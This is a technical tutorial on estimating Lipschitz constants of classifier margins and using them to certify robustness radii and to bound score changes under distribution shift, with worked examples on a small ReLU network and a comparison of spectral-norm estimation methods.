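# Lipschitz constants of classifier margins: estimating them and using them to bound score changes under input shift

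## Margins, Lipschitz constants and score distributions

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for a message. Most modern classifiers compute a score for every class and pick the class with the largest score. A small change in the input usually changes these scores a little. The Lipschitz constant of a function is an upper bound on the ratio between the change in its output and the distance its input has moved. If we know this bound for a classifier's scores and how far the inputs can move, we can limit how far the scores can move. An engineer can use this limit to prove that sensor noise or a few altered pixels will not change the class predicted for a given input. The limit also restricts how much a classifier's behavior can change when the inputs in use differ slightly from those it was tested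 on.

### Logits and margins

A class's logit is the raw score a classifier gives that class before any conversion to probabilities. Softmax, the usual conversion, exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so logits of 5 and 4 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

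A margin is the logit of one class minus the logit of a rival. Unless stated otherwise, it means the top class's logit minus the runner-up's, so logits of 5, 4 and 1 give a margin of 1. When the true label is available, some papers use the true class's logit in place of the top one. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) defines its "prediction margin" as the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, which is negative whenever the classifier is wrong.

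One small network will carry the worked numbers from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, a hidden layer h of two units, and two classes:

- h = ReLU(W1 x), with W1 = diag(2, 1)
- logits = W2 h, with W2 = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. The hidden layer is therefore h = (ReLU(2 x1), ReLU(x2)). The first logit is 2h1 + h2 and the second is h1 + 2h2, so the margin of class 1 over class 2 is h1 − h2, or

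margin = ReLU(2 x1) − ReLU(x2).

At the input (1, 1), the hidden layer is (2, 1) and the logits are 5 and 4, so the margin is 1. For this network, the margin is always the class 1 logit minus the class 2 logit, so the network predicts class 1 when the margin is positive and class 2 when it is negative. If neither input is positive, both logits are zero and the classes tie.

### Norms and their duals

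Measuring how far an input moves requires a choice of norm. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, so the vector (3, 4) has Euclidean norm √(9 + 16) = 5. It is the p = 2 case of the p-norm, which raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 the absolute values simply add, and (3, 4) has norm 7. As p grows without limit, the p-norm approaches the largest absolute value, so the infinity norm of (3, 4) is 4. The choice of norm determines which disturbances count as small. A limit on the infinity norm allows every pixel of an image to change slightly, whereas a limit on the 1-norm allows larger changes to individual pixels when very few of them change. Distances below are Euclidean unless another norm is named.

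Every norm has a dual norm, which measures slopes when the original norm measures moves. Suppose a function changes by a·v when the input moves by v, with a = (2, −1). The dual norm of a is the largest change that a move of length 1 can produce. If the Euclidean norm measures length, the best move is in the direction of a and the change is √5 ≈ 2.24, the Euclidean norm of a. For the infinity norm, the best move is v = (1, −1), which gives 3, the 1-norm of a. For the 1-norm, the best move is v = (1, 0), which gives 2, the infinity norm of a. In general, the p-norm and the q-norm are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

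### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant of f(x) = 3x is 3. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down a version of the Lipschitz condition in 1864, in work on Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants.

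Many papers call a function "L-Lipschitz" for any L that satisfies the inequality, even if a smaller L would too, and this causes confusion. Earlier papers listed the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), as 1, and others gave 1 for softmax. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the exact values as 1/4 for sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, so the older figures are valid upper bounds but not the smallest ones.

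Strictly speaking, a predicted class has no Lipschitz constant. In the running network, the inputs (1.001, 2) and (0.999, 2) lie on opposite sides of the line where the logits tie, so the prediction jumps from class 1 to class 2 over a distance of 0.002. The jump is just as large between points on opposite sides of the line that are even closer together. Brau and colleagues point out that "a Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz.

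A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds only inside a stated region. The function x² has no global constant because it gets steeper without limit, but its local constant between −1 and 1 is 2. Local constants can be much smaller than global ones in classifiers too. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) argues that an ideal robust classifier has nearly flat scores over large regions and sharp transitions between them. The transitions alone then determine the global constant, even though most inputs are far from any transition.

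### Gradients, Jacobians and the spectral norm

The gradient of a function with a single output is the vector of its partial derivatives, one for each input. Its length, the gradient norm, is the function's steepest slope at that point. At (1, 1) the running network's margin equals 2x1 − x2, so its gradient there is (2, −1) and its gradient norm is √5. The four quadrants of the input plane have four different gradients:

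| Region | Margin | Gradient | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | 2x1 − x2 | (2, −1) | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| x1 > 0, x2 < 0 | 2x1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| x1 < 0, x2 > 0 | −x2 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The largest entry in the last column, √5, is also the margin's global Lipschitz constant, because the Lipschitz constant L of a smooth function f equals G, the largest dual norm of its gradient ∇f at any point. To see this, consider moving in a straight line from x to x + δ. At a fraction t of the way, f changes at the rate ∇f(x + tδ)·δ. By the definition of the dual norm, this rate is at most the gradient's dual norm times ‖δ‖ (Hölder's inequality). Integrating the rate along the line shows that f changes by at most G‖δ‖, so L cannot exceed G. L also cannot be smaller than G, because at a point where the gradient's dual norm is G, a very short step in the steepest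 direction changes f by almost exactly G times the length of the step. For example, a sigmoid with output s has slope s(1 − s), which peaks at 1/4 when s = 1/2, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/4.

The argument works only if the straight line stays inside the region, so Luo and colleagues state the equality for convex domains, which contain the whole segment between any two of their points. On other domains the equality can fail badly. For example, if a circle of radius 1 is cut open at one point and f is the angle travelled from the cut, the slope along the circle is 1 everywhere, but two points just either side of the cut are almost touching and their values differ by nearly 2π.

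The gradient of a ReLU network does not exist on its kinks, which here are the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the rule still holds for functions made of smooth pieces, with the largest gradient norm taken over the pieces. The example network reaches its Lipschitz constant of √5 on the move from (1, 1) to (3, 0), where the margin rises by 5, from 1 to 6, over a distance of √5.

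With several outputs, the gradient becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which has one row of partial derivatives per output. For the two logits at (1, 1) it is W2 W1 = [[4, 1], [2, 2]], and subtracting the second row from the first gives the margin's gradient, (2, −1). The counterpart of the gradient norm is the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value and the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. W1 = diag(2, 1) has spectral norm 2. W2 stretches (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its spectral norm is 3. The Jacobian has spectral norm 4.84, which is the Lipschitz constant of the pair of logits. The margin's constant is less than half of that, because much of the change in one logit is matched by a change in the other in the same direction, which cancels in the subtraction.

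In a linear layer Wx + b, the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the outputs differ by W times the difference between the inputs. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the corresponding operator norm of W, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out. ReLU applied entry by entry has Lipschitz constant 1 in every p-norm, since it never increases the gap between two numbers.

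### Score distributions and the distance between them

Someone who runs a classifier on thousands of inputs cares more about the margins as a whole than about any single one. If the inputs are drawn from a distribution, their margins also have a distribution, called the score distribution. In the running network, suppose x2 is always 1 and x1 is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The margin is then 1, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability, its mean is 4, and the network always predicts class 1.

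We can measure a change in the input distribution by how far probability mass must move to turn the old distribution, P, into the new one, Q. In our example, the mass starts in equal quarters at the four values of x1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the mass must move. We write it as W1(P, Q), with the distributions in brackets, because W1 is also the name of the first weight matrix. The worst-case transport distance, W-infinity, is the smallest distance d for which the mass can be moved with none of it travelling further than d.

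Two changes show how these differ. In the first, a slide, every block moves one step to the left. In the second, a throw, the block at 1 moves to −3 and the other three stay where they are.

| | Values of x1 | W1(P, Q) | W-infinity | Margins | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 |
| Slide | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | −1, 1, 3, 5 | 2 |
| Throw | −3, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 4 | −1, 3, 5, 7 | 3.5 |

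The average trip is one step whether four blocks move 1 step each or one block moves 4 steps, and only W-infinity distinguishes the two cases. Both definitions take the smallest value over all plans, which matters because the same slide can be produced in different ways. For example, we could carry the block at 4 to 0 and leave the rest alone. The average trip would again be 1, but the longest would be 4, so this plan doesn't determine W-infinity, because moving every block one step gives a longest trip of 1. On a line, pairing the blocks in order from left to right always achieves both minima, so small examples are easy to work out by hand.

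### Two limits from one constant

The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change when a single input moves. If the margin at x is m, every input within distance r of x has a margin of at least m − Lr, so the predicted class cannot change within a distance of m/L, called the certified radius. At (1, 1) this radius is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A local constant can give a larger radius. At (−3, 2) the margin is −2, and the global constant gives a radius of 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. But the gradient norm is at most 1 everywhere within distance 2 of that input, which extends the radius to 2, exactly the distance at which the logits first tie. The bound depends only on how far the input moves, so it covers both accidental noise and deliberate attacks. An input that the classifier gets wrong stays wrong throughout its certified radius, because the bound guarantees only that the prediction is stable.

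The second use of L is to bound how much the margins change when the whole input distribution moves from P to Q. The mean margin can change by at most L times W1(P, Q), which is 2.24 for both the slide and the throw. The actual changes are 2 and 0.5. Replacing W1 with W-infinity gives a limit that applies to every score. The old and new margins can then be paired so that no pair differs by more than 2.24 after the slide, or 8.94 after the throw. The largest difference is actually 2 in both cases, so the limit is nearly exact for the slide but very loose for the throw. It is loose there because most of the movement is through the region where x1 is negative and the margin does not depend on x1.

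Neither use requires the exact constant L. Replacing L with a larger number keeps every limit true but weakens it, whereas a smaller number can make the limit false. The exact constant is usually infeasible to compute for large networks, so it matters a great deal whether a computed figure is above or below L.

### History

Lipschitz constants came into deep learning through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated a network as a chain of layers, bounded how much each layer can amplify a disturbance, and multiplied the bounds. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the bounds for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is close to 800,000. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that such a large upper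 bound fails to rule out adversarial examples but does not prove that they exist. *Parseval Networks* (2017) pointed out that the constant can grow exponentially with depth, and introduced a training penalty that pushes every weight matrix towards a spectral norm of 1. In the same year, Hein and Andriushchenko used the gradients in a ball around each input to prove a guarantee for that input. They evaluated these guarantees for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues then trained large networks to increase the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. Their method adds √2·c·L to the logit of every wrong class during training, where L is an upper bound on the constant of the network's logits and c is the radius the user wants, so the network fits an example well only when its margin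 exceeds the added amount. They noted that if c is extremely large, the best solution is a function that gives every input the same scores.

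## Choosing the margin, the norm and the input space

Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method includes a factor of √2 because they use a Lipschitz constant for the whole logit vector. The predicted class depends only on differences between logits, and a Lipschitz constant for those differences often gives a much larger certified radius for the same network. The norm and the input space also matter because they determine what it means for an input to move by 0.5.

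### A radius from the whole logit vector

Suppose a network's logit vector F has Lipschitz constant L when the p-norm measures both the inputs and the logits. If the margin at x is m, no move δ can change the predicted class if its length is less than

m / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Luo and colleagues prove this with Hölder's inequality:

1. Take the top class c and any rival j. Let e be the vector with 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The margin of c over j is e·F(x), so a move δ changes it by e·(F(x + δ) − F(x)).
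2. By Hölder's inequality, this change is at most the q-norm of e times the p-norm of F(x + δ) − F(x). The q-norm of e is (1 + 1)^(1/q) = 2^(1/q), and the p-norm of the change in F is at most L‖δ‖. The margin therefore falls by at most 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖.
3. Every rival starts at least m behind c. If 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖ is less than m, none of them can catch up.

| Norm | p | q | Factor 2^(1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
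| 1-norm | 1 | ∞ | 1 |
| Euclidean | 2 | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Infinity norm | ∞ | 1 | 2 |

The factor depends on how the output norm limits the combined change in two logits. Under the 1-norm, the absolute changes in all the logits add up to at most L‖δ‖, so the gap between two of them can close by at most L‖δ‖. Under the Euclidean norm, the gap closes most when the top logit falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival rises by the same amount, for a total of √2L‖δ‖. Under the infinity norm, each logit can move by L‖δ‖, so the gap can close by 2L‖δ‖.

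The factor of 2 also applies when we know only that each logit is L-Lipschitz, because the top logit could fall at rate L while the rival rises at rate L. The factor comes only from how we measure the change in the logits, so it doesn't depend on the input norm.

The factor 2^(1-1/p) in the radius's denominator is easy to miswrite as 2^(1/p). The two are equal for the Euclidean norm, so the error can go unnoticed until someone switches to the infinity norm, where it doubles the claimed radius. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, write the radius as the margin times 2^(1/p)/(2L), which is equivalent to the correct form. Brau and colleagues include input changes exactly as long as the radius, whereas Luo and colleagues exclude them. Excluding them is safer because two logits can tie at exactly that distance.

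### Bounding each margin directly

The alternative is to find a constant for each margin separately. If the margin of class c over class j has Lipschitz constant L_cj, it stays positive within a distance equal to its value at the input divided by L_cj. The certified radius is the smallest of these ratios over all other classes j. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. The runner-up does not always have the smallest ratio. If the top class leads the runner-up by 1 with a constant of 1, and leads a third class by 4 with a constant of 10, the ratios are 1 and 0.4, so the third class determines the radius.

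With exact constants, the pairwise radius is never smaller than the logit-vector radius, because L_cj is at most 2^(1/q) · L, as proved above. The difference can be large. At x = (1, 0.5), the network in the running example has hidden layer (2, 0.5), logits 4.5 and 3, and a margin of 1.5. The upper bound that takes the least compute is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which are 2 for W1 and 3 for W2. The logit vector's constant is therefore at most 6, and the margin's is at most 6√2 ≈ 8.49. To bound the margin directly, we replace W2 with the difference between its two rows, (1, −1), which has length √2. The bound is then 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

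| Method | Constant for the margin | Certified radius at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit vector, product bound: 6 × √2 | 8.49 | 0.18 |
| Each logit singly, exact: 4.12 × 2 | 8.25 | 0.18 |
| Logit vector, exact: 4.84 × √2 | 6.85 | 0.22 |
| Margin, product bound: 2 × √2 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Margin, exact: √5 | 2.24 | 0.67 |

Computing the logit vector's Lipschitz constant exactly raises the radius only from 0.18 to 0.22. A crude bound on the margin's constant gives a much larger radius because the two logits mostly rise and fall together, while the logit-vector radius assumes the worst case, in which all of the change moves them in opposite directions.

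The logit-vector radius can be made arbitrarily small without changing the pairwise radius. For example, adding 100·x1 to both logits leaves every margin and prediction unchanged but raises the exact Lipschitz constant of the logit vector from 4.84 to about 146. At (1, 0.5), the logit-vector radius drops to 0.007, while the pairwise radius stays at 0.67.

The advantage of using the logit vector is that one Lipschitz constant covers every pair of classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, although only the 999 that involve the predicted class matter for a single input. If the last layer is linear, the pairs also share most of the computation, because the earlier layers are the same and only the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix changes.

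### When the radius is tight

The logit-vector formula cannot be improved if we know only m and L. Consider a network with one input and two logits that start m apart and each move toward the other at a rate of L/2^(1/p). Its logit vector has Lipschitz constant L, and the logits tie at exactly the certified radius.

For a particular network, the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top logits tie. Some papers call this distance the "input margin" and the gap between logits the "logit margin". The pairwise radius equals the distance when the margin falls at its maximum rate along the whole shortest path to the boundary, as it does from (1, 0.5). The nearest boundary point is (0.4, 0.8), where both logits are 2.4, and the margin falls with slope √5 along the segment between the two points. The segment's length is 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67,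 which matches the last row of the table.

In most networks, the margin changes more slowly in some places than its Lipschitz constant allows, and there the certified radius underestimates the distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues describe an exception, the signed distance classifier, whose margin is designed to have a gradient norm of 1 and to equal the distance to the boundary. Its certified radius is therefore the length of the smallest input change that can alter the prediction.

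### Radii from local constants

A local constant gives a valid radius only if the input stays in the region where the constant holds. If the margin's constant is L_R within distance R of x, the certified radius is the smaller of R and m/L_R. A shorter move stays inside the region and cannot bring the margin to zero. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee has this form. With several rival classes, we compute the radius for each and keep the smallest.

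Choosing R involves a trade-off. The running network's margin is 2 at (1, −3). Every input within distance 3 of that point has x2 ≤ 0, where the margin's slope is at most 2.

- With R = 0.5, the radius is 0.5, because the region ends there.
- With any R from 1 to 3, the radius is 2/2 = 1. This is the true distance to the nearest tie, at (0, −3).
- With R above 3, the region includes inputs where the slope is √5, so the radius falls to 2/√5 ≈ 0.89.

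A region that is too small caps the radius, and one that is too large includes steep slopes far from the input. The radius from any R is valid, so we can try several choices of R and keep the largest radius.

### Choosing the norm

The margin's exact constant is the largest dual norm of its gradient, so it depends on the norm we choose for the input. In the running network, the steepest gradient is (2, −1) for all three of the usual norms:

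| Norm on the input | Constant | Radius at (1, 0.5) | A nearest tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 2 | 0.75 | (0.25, 0.5) |
| Euclidean | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.67 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Infinity norm | 3 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) |

All three radii are exact, but they cover different disturbances. The 1-norm radius allows x1 to fall by almost 0.75 if x2 is fixed, while the infinity-norm radius allows both inputs to move by almost 0.5 at once. The norm should match the disturbance that worries the user, such as slight noise at every pixel (infinity norm) or a few dead pixels (1-norm).

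Converting a radius from one norm to another can make it much smaller. If every entry of a d-dimensional move has size at most r, the move's Euclidean length can still be as much as r√d. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and √3072 ≈ 55. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an infinity-norm radius of only 0.009, or about 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An infinity-norm radius is also a valid Euclidean radius without any reduction, because a move's Euclidean length is never smaller than the size of its largest entry.

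One could avoid the conversion by limiting the infinity-norm constant from the start, but Zhang and colleagues proved that this works badly for ordinary networks, which alternate affine layers with elementwise activations such as ReLU. They limited every layer's infinity-norm constant to 1 and considered inputs with d entries, each 0 or 1, labelled by simple rules such as "all entries are 1" or "at least one entry is 1". Any two different inputs are at infinity-norm distance 1, so some classifier with a constant of 1 achieves a radius of 1/2 on every input. For each of these rules, however, there is a dataset on which no ordinary network with this limit can certify a radius above 1/(2d) for all the inputs. With d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, this is about 0.0006. This bound on the radius does not apply to networks whose units can also compute a maximum or sort their inputs.

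### The scale of logits and inputs

Multiplying every logit by 10 changes no prediction. At (1, 0.5), it raises the example network's margin from 1.5 to 15 and the margin's Lipschitz constant from 2.24 to 22.4, so the radius, which is the margin divided by the constant, stays at 0.67. Because only this ratio is a distance in input space, a smaller constant or a larger margin does not necessarily mean a more stable prediction.

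Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, rewards large gaps between logits. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that these gaps can grow without moving the decision boundary further from the data, for example if the scores change rapidly near the boundary. They add a term to the loss that rewards a large certified radius. Because the smallest ratio over all rivals is not differentiable everywhere, they replace it with a smooth approximation that never exceeds it and is therefore also a valid certified radius. With K classes, the approximation falls short by at most log(K − 1)/t, where t is a sharpness setting.

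Rescaling every input by the same factor leaves the guarantee unchanged. If we store pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the constant becomes 255 times smaller and the radius 255 times larger. But rescaling some inputs and not others changes which disturbances the guarantee covers. Suppose we measure the running network's second input in units a tenth of the size, so that v = 10·x2. Near our input, the margin is now 2x1 − v/10, its constant is about 2.00, and the radius rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The larger radius covers less movement in x2, because a move of 0.75 in v is a move of only 0.075 in x2.

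Image classifiers often have a preprocessing step that divides each colour channel by its standard deviation. A Lipschitz constant for the layers after this step applies to the rescaled pixels. If the standard deviation is 0.25 in every channel, the constant for the original pixels is four times larger and the radius is four times smaller.

### Logits or probabilities

Since softmax preserves the order of the classes, we could also certify a prediction from the gap between the top two probabilities, but this usually gives a smaller radius. With two classes, the top probability is the sigmoid of the margin. At (1, 0.5), the running network's probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, a gap of 0.64. The gap's Lipschitz constant is √5/2 ≈ 1.12, so the radius is 0.57 instead of the 0.67 obtained from the margin.

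Using probabilities instead of logits reduces the radius much more at points further from the boundary. At (10, 0.5) the margin is 19.5, and the logits give a radius of 8.72, which is again the true distance. The probability gap cannot exceed 1, so its radius is at most 1/1.12 ≈ 0.89 for any input. Softmax is nearly flat where the classifier is confident, but a global constant must cover its steepest slope, which is at the boundary.

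Rescaling the logits does not cancel out for probabilities either, even though it leaves the decision boundary in the same place. If we multiply the logits by 10, the gap at (1, 0.5) rises to almost 1, but its Lipschitz constant rises to 11.2, so the radius drops to 0.09. If we divide them by 10, the radius rises to 0.67.

Bounds on probabilities are still useful when the probability itself matters, for example if a system sends every case below 90% to a human reviewer. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the constant of the probabilities is at most half that of the logit vector. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) derive a tighter constant for a linear classifier that applies softmax to Wx + b. Let D be the largest Euclidean distance between any two rows of W. The constant is D/(2√2) for changes in the probabilities measured in the Euclidean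 norm, and D/2 for changes measured in the 1-norm. Any vector added to every row of W cancels in D, as it does in a margin.

The running network's last layer is a classifier of this kind, with the hidden layer as its input. The rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) are √2 apart, so the Euclidean constant is 1/2. Halving the spectral norm of W2 gives 3/2, three times larger. The 1-norm version is convenient for thresholds because it also bounds the change in each class's probability. The probabilities always sum to 1, so at most half of the total change can go to any one class, and no class's probability can change by more than D/4 times the distance moved.

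Chen and Xia present these constants as exact, but that requires an extra condition. Their proof splits the probability equally between the two classes whose rows of W are farthest apart, leaving none for the others. Inputs can get arbitrarily close to this split if there are only two classes or if the rows of W are linearly independent. Otherwise, it may be impossible. For example, take three classes with weights 0, 1 and 2 on a single input and no biases. The outer classes have equal probability only when all three classes have probability 1/3. The formula gives 0.71, but the true Euclidean constant is 0.47. The formula is still a valid upper bound, so guarantees that rely on it still hold.

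### Pixels, token embeddings and hidden features

The choice of input space limits how useful a guarantee about input shift can be. Pixel space is the simplest case. A change in brightness has a physical meaning, and a radius applies to any process that alters the image, provided the total change stays within that radius.

Text has no such scale. A language model converts each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a vector called its embedding. A classifier's scores can have a Lipschitz constant with respect to these vectors, but someone editing a text can only replace one embedding with another token's, not move it slightly. If the nearest alternative is at distance 1 and the certified radius is 0.5, the guarantee is true but covers no replacements. Inserting a word shifts every later token by one position, so the total distance can be very large. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend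 a distance between the texts themselves, such as the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

Hidden features are the values a network computes in an intermediate layer, usually the one just before the final linear layer, or "head". Treating them as the input makes the mathematics much easier because the margin of class c over class j is then linear, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weight rows. In the running network this difference is (1, −1), with Euclidean length √2. At the input (1, 0.5) the features are (2, 0.5) and the margin is 1.5, so the radius in feature space is 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06. This is the exact distance from the features to the line where the logits tie.

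This guarantee applies to changes in the features, and a small change in the raw input can change the features a lot. A guarantee for raw inputs also needs a Lipschitz constant for the layers that compute the features. In the running network that constant is 2, so a radius of 1.06 in feature space becomes 0.53 in input space, the same radius that the product bound for the margin gives. In a large network, nearly all of the difficulty is in bounding these lower layers, and an exact constant for the head does not reduce it.

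Features are more useful when we can measure their movement directly. Chen and Xia note that constants for large networks, such as the image classifier ResNet-50, are still hard to analyse. In their image experiments they treat the features as the inputs, using 128 features from a small convolutional network in one task and 2,048 from ResNet-50 in another. They pass images from the old and new distributions through the same network and compare the resulting features, so they need a constant only for the head. Both the distances and the constant depend on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature and halving the head's weights leaves all the logits unchanged, but it doubles every distance and halves the head's constant. A feature distance from one network therefore cannot be combined with a head constant from another, or even from a retrained version of the same network.

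## Upper bounds from the spectral norms of the layers

A network applies its layers in sequence, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. If the first layer has constant 2 and the second has constant 3, moving the input by r moves the first layer's output by at most 2r and the second's by at most 6r. Szegedy and colleagues computed this product bound for AlexNet. Computing it requires the weights but no data, and it holds for every input.

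### Combining the layers

The procedure for an ordinary classifier has five steps:

1. Bound each linear layer by its spectral norm, ignoring the biases.
2. Look up the constant of each activation function. It is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for sigmoid. Luo and colleagues give about 1.13 for GELU and 1.1 for Swish, two smooth alternatives to ReLU.
3. Multiply the constants along the chain.
4. Where two branches rejoin by addition, add their constants. A residual block outputs x + φ(x), where φ is a small stack of layers, so its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of φ.
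5. For the margin of class c over class j, replace the last weight matrix with the difference between its rows c and j.

For the running network's margin, this gives the bound of 2.83 from the previous section. The procedure works only if every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the standard attention layers in transformers do not have one.

Constants slightly above 1 compound in deep networks. Twelve GELU activations contribute a factor of 1.13^12 ≈ 4.3 before we count any weights. The bound grows faster with residual blocks. If φ has constant 1 in each of 20 blocks, the bound is 2^20, about a million. The sum rule also doesn't account for cancellation. If φ(x) = −x, the block x + φ(x) outputs zero for every input, but the rule gives it a constant of 2.

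For networks with more complicated branching, Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the constants along each path. They also bound each block separately and multiply the results. The two bounds are equal if they use the same constants, although Luo and colleagues describe the second as much tighter. For two residual blocks, the product (1 + a)(1 + b) expands to 1 + a + b + ab, which has one term for each of the four paths. Working block by block takes less computation, but it gives a smaller bound only if we have a better constant for some block than that block's path sum.

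### Computing a spectral norm

A full singular value decomposition gives a matrix's spectral norm directly, but its cost grows as the cube of the matrix's size. Power iteration is the usual alternative. It needs only products of the matrix with vectors:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv. Its length is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Multiply Wv by the transpose of W, rescale the result to length 1, and use it as the new v.
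4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

For W1 = diag(2, 1), suppose v starts in the direction (1, 1). Each round multiplies the first entry of v by 4 relative to the second, so v turns towards (1, 0), the direction that W1 stretches most. The estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. They approach 2 from below because the spectral norm is the largest possible length of Wv, so no choice of v can give a higher estimate.

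Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. Delattre (2025), in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, develops it as a practical algorithm:

1. Compute the Frobenius norm of W, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the biggest one.
2. Replace W with its Gram matrix, WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of the old ones.
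3. Compute the Frobenius norm again and take a root to undo the squaring: the square root after one replacement, the fourth root after two, the eighth root after three.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

With each squaring, the largest singular value accounts for more of the sum. For W1, the successive matrices are diag(2, 1), diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1), with Frobenius norms √5, √17 and √257.

| Estimate | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
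|---|---|---|
| First | 1.58 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Second | 1.96 | √17 to the power 1/2 ≈ 2.03 |
| Third | 2.00 (1.997) | √257 to the power 1/4 ≈ 2.001 |

The entries soon become too large to store. After seven squarings, the first entry would be 2^128, which overflows ordinary 32-bit numbers. Delattre's algorithm therefore divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each squaring and keeps a running total of the logarithms of these divisors. It uses this total to restore the scale at the end, because otherwise the result would not be a guaranteed upper bound.

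Power iteration is slow when the two largest singular values are close, and it can appear to have converged when it has not. If we start it on W1 from the direction (0.01, 1), the first two estimates are 1.0002 and 1.002. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 1% would return 1.002, about half the true value. Three more iterations would raise the estimate to 1.90.

Delattre compared the methods on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000. Gram iteration always reached the reference value, to numerical precision, in fewer than 15 iterations, which took about a millisecond on a GPU. Power iteration took at least 90 iterations and sometimes as many as 5,000, and its estimates were below the reference value throughout. However, power iteration needs less memory, since it can run on any layer that we can apply to a vector, while Gram iteration has to store and multiply whole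 matrices.

The direction of an error in the spectral norms matters more than its size, because only underestimates can lead to false guarantees. If power iteration underestimates the norm by 2% in each of ten layers, the product is 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82 of its proper value, and the certified radius is 22% too large. Overestimates of 2% would also compound, making the product 22% too large, but they would only make the radius smaller than necessary.

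### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Software stores these weights as an array with four dimensions: output channels, input channels, height h and width w. Reshaping this array into a matrix with one row per output channel gives a matrix whose spectral norm generally differs from the layer's. The matrix maps one patch of the image to the output at one position, but the layer applies it to many overlapping patches, so a change in one pixel affects several outputs.

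A single-channel 3 × 3 kernel of ones reshapes into a row of nine ones, which has spectral norm 3. But if every pixel of the image rises by 1, every output away from the edges rises by 9, so the layer's norm on a large image is close to 9. Using 3 instead of 9 in ten such layers would make the product of their norms 59,049 times too small.

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) points out that the reshaped matrix is a submatrix of the matrix that represents the whole layer, so its norm cannot exceed the layer's. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) still gets an upper bound from a reshaped kernel. It arranges the weights in a matrix whose rows combine the output channels with the kernel's height h and whose columns combine the input channels with its width w. The layer's norm is at most √(hw) times the norm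 of this matrix. For the kernel of ones, the matrix is 3 × 3 with norm 3, so the bound is √9 · 3 = 9. The bound takes very little compute, but for other 3 × 3 kernels it can be up to three times the layer's actual norm.

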